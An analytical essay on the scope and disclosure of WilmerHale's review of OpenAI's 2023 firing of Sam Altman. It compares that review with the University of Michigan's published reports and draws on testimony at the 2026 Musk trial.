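The detail in the published report let outsiders do their own checking. The Dartmouth, Dartmouth College's student newspaper, used it to reconstruct what the college's president, Phil Hanlon, had known about Philbert when Hanlon was Michigan's provost. The paper could report which warnings Hanlon had received, whom he had called, and where WilmerHale thought he should have turned to trained investigators. OpenAI's summary has too little detail for anyone to do the same for Altman or the directors who fired him.

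The Michigan inquiry was also far larger on paper, since OpenAI reported only "more than 30,000 documents" and "dozens of interviews". But Michigan's figure counts documents collected, while OpenAI's counts documents reviewed. The inquiries also differed in scope, since Philbert's misconduct spanned two decades and several university offices and the OpenAI review centered on one decision by a small board. The difference in size therefore probably has little to do with either client's wishes.

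The client decides whether the findings are published. The type of client surely has some influence, since Michigan is a public university whose regents answer to the state's voters, while OpenAI is a private organization with investors and lawsuits to worry about. But this does not fully explain the contrast, because Michigan has since been less open itself. In 2026 it published only a summary of a $12 million investigation of its athletic department by another law firm, Jenner & Block, which had interviewed about 300 people. *Michigan Omitted Key Details on Probe Into Its Athletic Department* (Brown, 2026) recounts that The Wall Street Journal then obtained the slideshow the lawyers had shown to officials and found "a series of potential red flags" missing from the summary. The university replied that it had shared the principal findings. Private companies can also choose openness. Bloomberg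 Law mentions a civil rights audit of Starbucks that the law firm Covington & Burling published.

So even though OpenAI was a private organization, Taylor and Summers could have asked WilmerHale for a report written to be published. Michigan promised transparency in 2020 before it knew how bad the findings would be, which made it hard to back out. Taylor made no such promise on December 8, so he and Summers could decide how much to disclose after hearing what the lawyers found.

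## What the committee was asked to do, and what its mandate left open

A board normally creates a committee by passing a resolution that defines its mandate, which covers what the committee may examine, what powers it has and whom it reports to. OpenAI does not appear to have published a resolution or charter for the Special Committee. One probably exists, since the board put the powers of a later committee, the Safety and Security Committee, in writing. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), by advocates who monitor OpenAI's restructuring, asks the company to release the board's written consent on that later committee's authority.

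Without such a document, outsiders have to reconstruct the Special Committee's mandate from public statements. Altman and Taylor described the planned review in November and December 2023, and OpenAI described it again in the summary it published on March 8, 2024, after the review ended. The 2023 statements are better evidence of what the board set out to do, but they give very little detail. The summary gives more, but OpenAI published it knowing the outcome, so it may describe what the lawyers ended up doing rather than what Taylor and Summers first asked of them.

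| Part of the mandate | 2023 messages | March 2024 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Events | "recent events" | The removal of Altman and Brockman from the board, and Altman's firing |
| Issues | Not stated | Issues already before the prior board, and others that WilmerHale identified |
| Access to people and documents | Not stated | "the resources and authority necessary" |
| Reporting | A committee would "oversee" the review | WilmerHale briefed the committee several times |
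| Power to decide | Not stated | The committee recommended and the full board decided |
| Deadline | None, though the review would be "timely" | None mentioned |
| Publication | Not stated | The committee released a summary |
| Confidentiality for witnesses | Not stated | Not stated |

### Which events

By November 29, "recent events" could have covered the firing, Microsoft's job offers, the staff letter and the settlement that put Taylor and Summers on the board. Readers at the time interpreted the phrase differently. On December 8, Bloomberg Law reported that the lawyers would investigate the events that led to Altman's removal, which would exclude everything after November 17. A month later, the consumer group Public Citizen (2024) described the subject as "the transition events", which sounds more like the whole episode.

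The wording of the March 2024 summary is closer to Bloomberg Law's. According to the summary, the committee hired WilmerHale to review "the events concerning" the removals of November 17. That phrase could include the aftermath, but the findings barely address it. They cover the prior board's reasons, its process and its public statement. The finding closest to the aftermath is that the directors had not expected to destabilize the company. OpenAI reported no finding about Microsoft's role in Altman's return or how the negotiators chose the new board.

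Drawing on the review, the committee recommended that the board endorse "the November 21 decision" to rehire Altman and Brockman, which was part of the same settlement that gave Taylor and Summers their seats. WilmerHale may well have studied the four days between the firing and the settlement, since executives interviewed about the firing would almost certainly have mentioned them. But OpenAI published nothing from the lawyers on whether rehiring Altman was the right decision.

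### What the lawyers could look into

The best evidence for a broad mandate is the summary's statement that WilmerHale evaluated the "management and governance issues" that people had brought to the prior board's attention, along with "additional issues" that the firm identified itself. The first group presumably includes the complaints in Sutskever's memo. The additional issues suggest that the lawyers did not have to work from a fixed list. However, OpenAI did not name any of the issues or say whether WilmerHale needed the committee's approval to add one.

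The reforms that the board announced on the same day may hint at what the mandate covered. The board adopted new governance guidelines, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy, set up an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors, and created more board committees. Conflicts of interest had troubled at least one former director. Shivon Zilis, who sat on the board from 2020 to 2023, testified in 2026 that a proposed deal with the nuclear fusion company Helion had seemed "super out of left field". Altman and Brockman had both invested in Helion, though Local News Matters reports that they disclosed their interests and did not vote. Still, OpenAI did not say that the reforms came out of the review, and Taylor had promised better governance before WilmerHale started work.

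The statement that WilmerHale had the authority it needed is the committee's own assessment. A law firm cannot compel anyone to talk. The board could tell employees to cooperate and could open the company's files, but it could not require cooperation from Toner and McCauley, who had left, or from anyone at Microsoft. OpenAI wrote that "many" employees cooperated, as did current and former directors. The lawyers interviewed members of the prior board, executives, advisers to the prior board and "other pertinent witnesses". OpenAI did not name those interviewed, give an exact count or say whether anyone had refused.

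OpenAI also did not say whether the more than 30,000 documents WilmerHale reviewed included private text messages, which would have been important evidence about the days after the firing. Altman's texts with Microsoft executives about the new board became public only through Musk's lawsuit, and it is unclear whether WilmerHale saw them. Still, the dozens of interviews and 30,000 documents covered in three months make it unlikely that the review was purely ceremonial.

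### Reporting, deciding and what nobody promised

WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers on "the progress and conclusions" of the review. They therefore heard results while the work was under way and could have steered it, though there is no evidence that they did so improperly. One reason to hold such briefings is that the client can ask for more work on a promising lead.

The committee's role in the final decision seems to have been advisory, since it made a recommendation and the board then expressed "full confidence" in Altman and Brockman. Nothing in the public statements ruled out a recommendation that Altman leave again. Taylor said in the announcement, "We have unanimously concluded that Sam and Greg are the right leaders for OpenAI." If he was speaking for the board, then D'Angelo, who had voted to fire Altman in November, supported him in March. D'Angelo may have changed his mind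 because of what WilmerHale found, or he may have decided that a second upheaval would be worse than keeping Altman.

Altman also regained the board seat that the prior board had refused him during the settlement talks. The summary does not list this among the committee's recommendations. The committee may have proposed it, but the published text supports only the claim that Taylor and Summers recommended endorsing the decision to rehire him.

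The 2023 messages included no deadline, no promise of publication, and no assurance of confidentiality for witnesses. The missing assurance could have affected the evidence, because an employee who had complained about Altman before the firing would have been talking to the lawyers after he had returned as head of the company. Attorney-client privilege would have offered little comfort, since it belongs to the client, not the witness. WilmerHale may have given people assurances in private. Internet forums contain unconfirmed claims about the review's scope and how it protected witnesses.

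### The firing, Altman's conduct or his fitness to lead

Neither Altman nor Taylor wrote in 2023 that the review would examine Altman's conduct, although press reports of the settlement had said it would. The summary contains conclusions about the firing, Altman's conduct and his fitness to lead OpenAI, but treats them very unequally.

Most of the findings concern the firing. WilmerHale found that the prior board fired Altman because trust between them had broken down, and that the directors believed removing him would ease internal management problems. It concluded that they acted within their "broad discretion" but on an "abridged timeframe", without warning key stakeholders, making a full inquiry or letting Altman respond to their concerns. Murati, who had wanted Altman back, similarly said in a deposition the jury watched in 2026 that the board "had not followed a process that could be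 trusted", according to The Verge's live trial coverage (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). This part of the review looks sound, since many people saw how abruptly the directors acted.

The prior board had announced that the firing followed "a deliberative review process". WilmerHale concluded that there had been no full inquiry, but also that the announcement "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". These conclusions are consistent if the second means only that the directors had given their real reasons. On that reading, WilmerHale confirmed that the directors believed Altman had not been candid with them, but did not confirm that they were right.

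The summary's only clause about the conduct itself is that it "did not mandate removal", which presumably means that Altman had done nothing so serious that the board had to fire him. That is a low standard for a chief executive to meet. Many boards dismiss chief executives whose conduct did not force them to, and a board with broad discretion is free to do so. Fortune's *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board* (2024) reported the findings about discretion and conduct in the same sentence. Together, they are compatible with almost any view of whether the firing was wise, including that Altman repeatedly misled the board or that the directors overreacted.

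OpenAI was more specific about what had not caused the firing, saying that the decision "did not arise out of concerns" about product safety or security, the pace of development, the company's finances, or its statements to investors, customers or business partners. This answered a good deal of speculation. Lopatto (2026), also covering the trial for The Verge, recalled people wondering in 2023 whether Altman had done something criminal. The finding was also useful to OpenAI because the Securities and Exchange Commission was interested in the company's statements to investors. But the finding is about the directors' motives, so WilmerHale could have reached it without checking whether OpenAI's products were safe or its statements to investors were accurate. The summary contains no conclusion on either point.

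Toner's testimony in 2026 suggests that the board's concerns about candor and safety overlapped. In her video deposition, she said that Altman had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products, Local News Matters reported. One of her examples was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023 without a review by the Deployment Safety Board, a joint body of OpenAI and Microsoft that vetted potentially risky models. Altman had told the directors that the model did not need one. By her account, the board fired Altman over his honesty and resistance to oversight, but safety was among the things he had not been honest about. WilmerHale's finding could therefore be literally true and still leave readers thinking that safety had nothing to do with the firing.

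The conclusions about fitness to lead came from the committee and the board, and OpenAI attributed none of them to WilmerHale. According to the summary, the committee expressed its confidence in Altman and Brockman "with knowledge of the review's findings", which is weaker than saying that the findings justified it. The accompanying announcement goes further and describes the board's confidence as "based on the record developed by WilmerHale". Directors are entitled to make this kind of judgment, and Taylor and Summers had by then worked with Altman for three months, but the summary includes no assessment by the lawyers of how Altman ran the company.

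WilmerHale's lawyers seem to have judged mainly the firing, with a one-line verdict on Altman's conduct, and the committee added its own verdict on his leadership. OpenAI did not claim that WilmerHale had cleared Altman of the accusation about candor, but someone who read only the headline, that a law firm had investigated and the board had full confidence in him, could easily have assumed it.

### The dispute over scope and disclosure

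In The Economist in May 2024, Toner and McCauley objected that OpenAI had given few specifics to support the verdict on conduct and had not released the investigation's report to employees, the press or the public.

Taylor and Summers replied in the same magazine, in a passage quoted in the forum post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks*, that they regretted that Toner "continues to revisit issues that were thoroughly examined" by the review. Their reply does little to answer the complaint about disclosure, because outsiders cannot judge how thorough a review was if they cannot see any of it. It is more informative about scope, because the committee's only two members stated that the review had covered the issues Toner was raising, some of which dated from well before November 2023.

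One of them is the launch of ChatGPT, which Toner has said she learned of from screenshots on Twitter. Taylor and Summers answered that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 as a research project, and that the model behind it had already been available for more than eight months. That is a reasonable argument that the launch did not look important beforehand, but it does not contradict Toner's claim that nobody told her. Robertson and colleagues report that Zilis, who was on the board at the time, later testified that the "entire board" had voiced extreme concern about the lack of communication. If the review examined this thoroughly, it should have established what the directors knew and whether Altman ought to have told them, but OpenAI published no finding on it.

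Public Citizen made a different complaint while the review was still going on. On January 9, 2024, its president, Robert Weissman, wrote to California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, asking him to investigate whether OpenAI's nonprofit had come under the effective control of its own for-profit business and, if so, to seek to dissolve the nonprofit and transfer its assets to other charities. Weissman pointed to Microsoft's offer to hire the staff, the employees' interest in a planned sale of their shares, the departure of the directors who had tried to remove Altman, and Microsoft's new observer seat. He mentioned the WilmerHale review only as background and did not criticize its scope.

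Still, all the evidence in his letter concerned how the firing was reversed, which a review centered on the firing would miss and the published findings do not address. The committee's defenders could fairly respond that supervising charities is the attorney general's job, and that a law firm working for OpenAI would have been a poor substitute. The attorneys general of California and Delaware did eventually take up the question of control. In 2025 they allowed OpenAI to restructure in exchange for 20 concessions, Not For Private Gain reports, and the nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. But the board had asked the committee to oversee a review of "recent events", so the committee could have had WilmerHale examine the pressure on the prior board as well as that board's mistakes.

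Zilis criticized the review when she testified in May 2026. She said she was worried about the expulsion of the directors who had voted against Altman. But she also believed that the firm OpenAI had hired to investigate did not tell the public what really happened, and according to Robertson and colleagues, she found this "more concerning than anything else". Apart from the quoted phrase, this is the reporter's paraphrase.

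There are good reasons to treat her testimony with care. Zilis has four children with Musk and has worked at three of his companies, and his lawyers called her as a witness and represented her. OpenAI's lawyer repeatedly challenged her over differences between her answers in court and in her deposition. She had also left the board before the firing, and she texted Altman afterward that she had "no idea what's going on", so she had no first-hand knowledge of what the review should have disclosed. Her complaint was also arguably aimed at the wrong party, because WilmerHale reported to the committee, which decided what to release.

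The trial does support her on the narrow point about disclosure, though. Murati said in her deposition that Altman had undermined her, set executives against each other and told people what they wanted to hear. Sutskever testified that the directors had chosen the phrase "not consistently candid" carefully, and that he had documented incidents involving Altman with help from others at OpenAI, Lopatto reported. The accusers had fallen out with Altman or had once tried to remove him, and WilmerHale may have had good grounds for discounting some of their accusations. But it very likely heard many of them, since it interviewed executives and members of the prior board. The public learned what they were only two years later, through a rival's lawsuit.

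Taylor, who testified on May 11 and 12 as OpenAI's first witness, could have answered some of this under oath. Lopatto's live blog entries on his testimony cover OpenAI's lack of profits, a deal with the online forum Reddit, Musk's attempt to buy OpenAI and the nonprofit's funding of medical research, but not the review. A live blog leaves a lot out, so he may have discussed it. His silence would not be surprising, though, since Gonzalez Rogers had already limited what witnesses could tell the jury about the review. Courthouse News (2026) reported that on the first morning of his testimony she also disallowed most questions to him about the attorneys general's role in the 2025 restructuring. As far as the press coverage shows, nobody asked Taylor, the only committee member still on the board, to tell the jury what he and Summers had instructed WilmerHale to find out.
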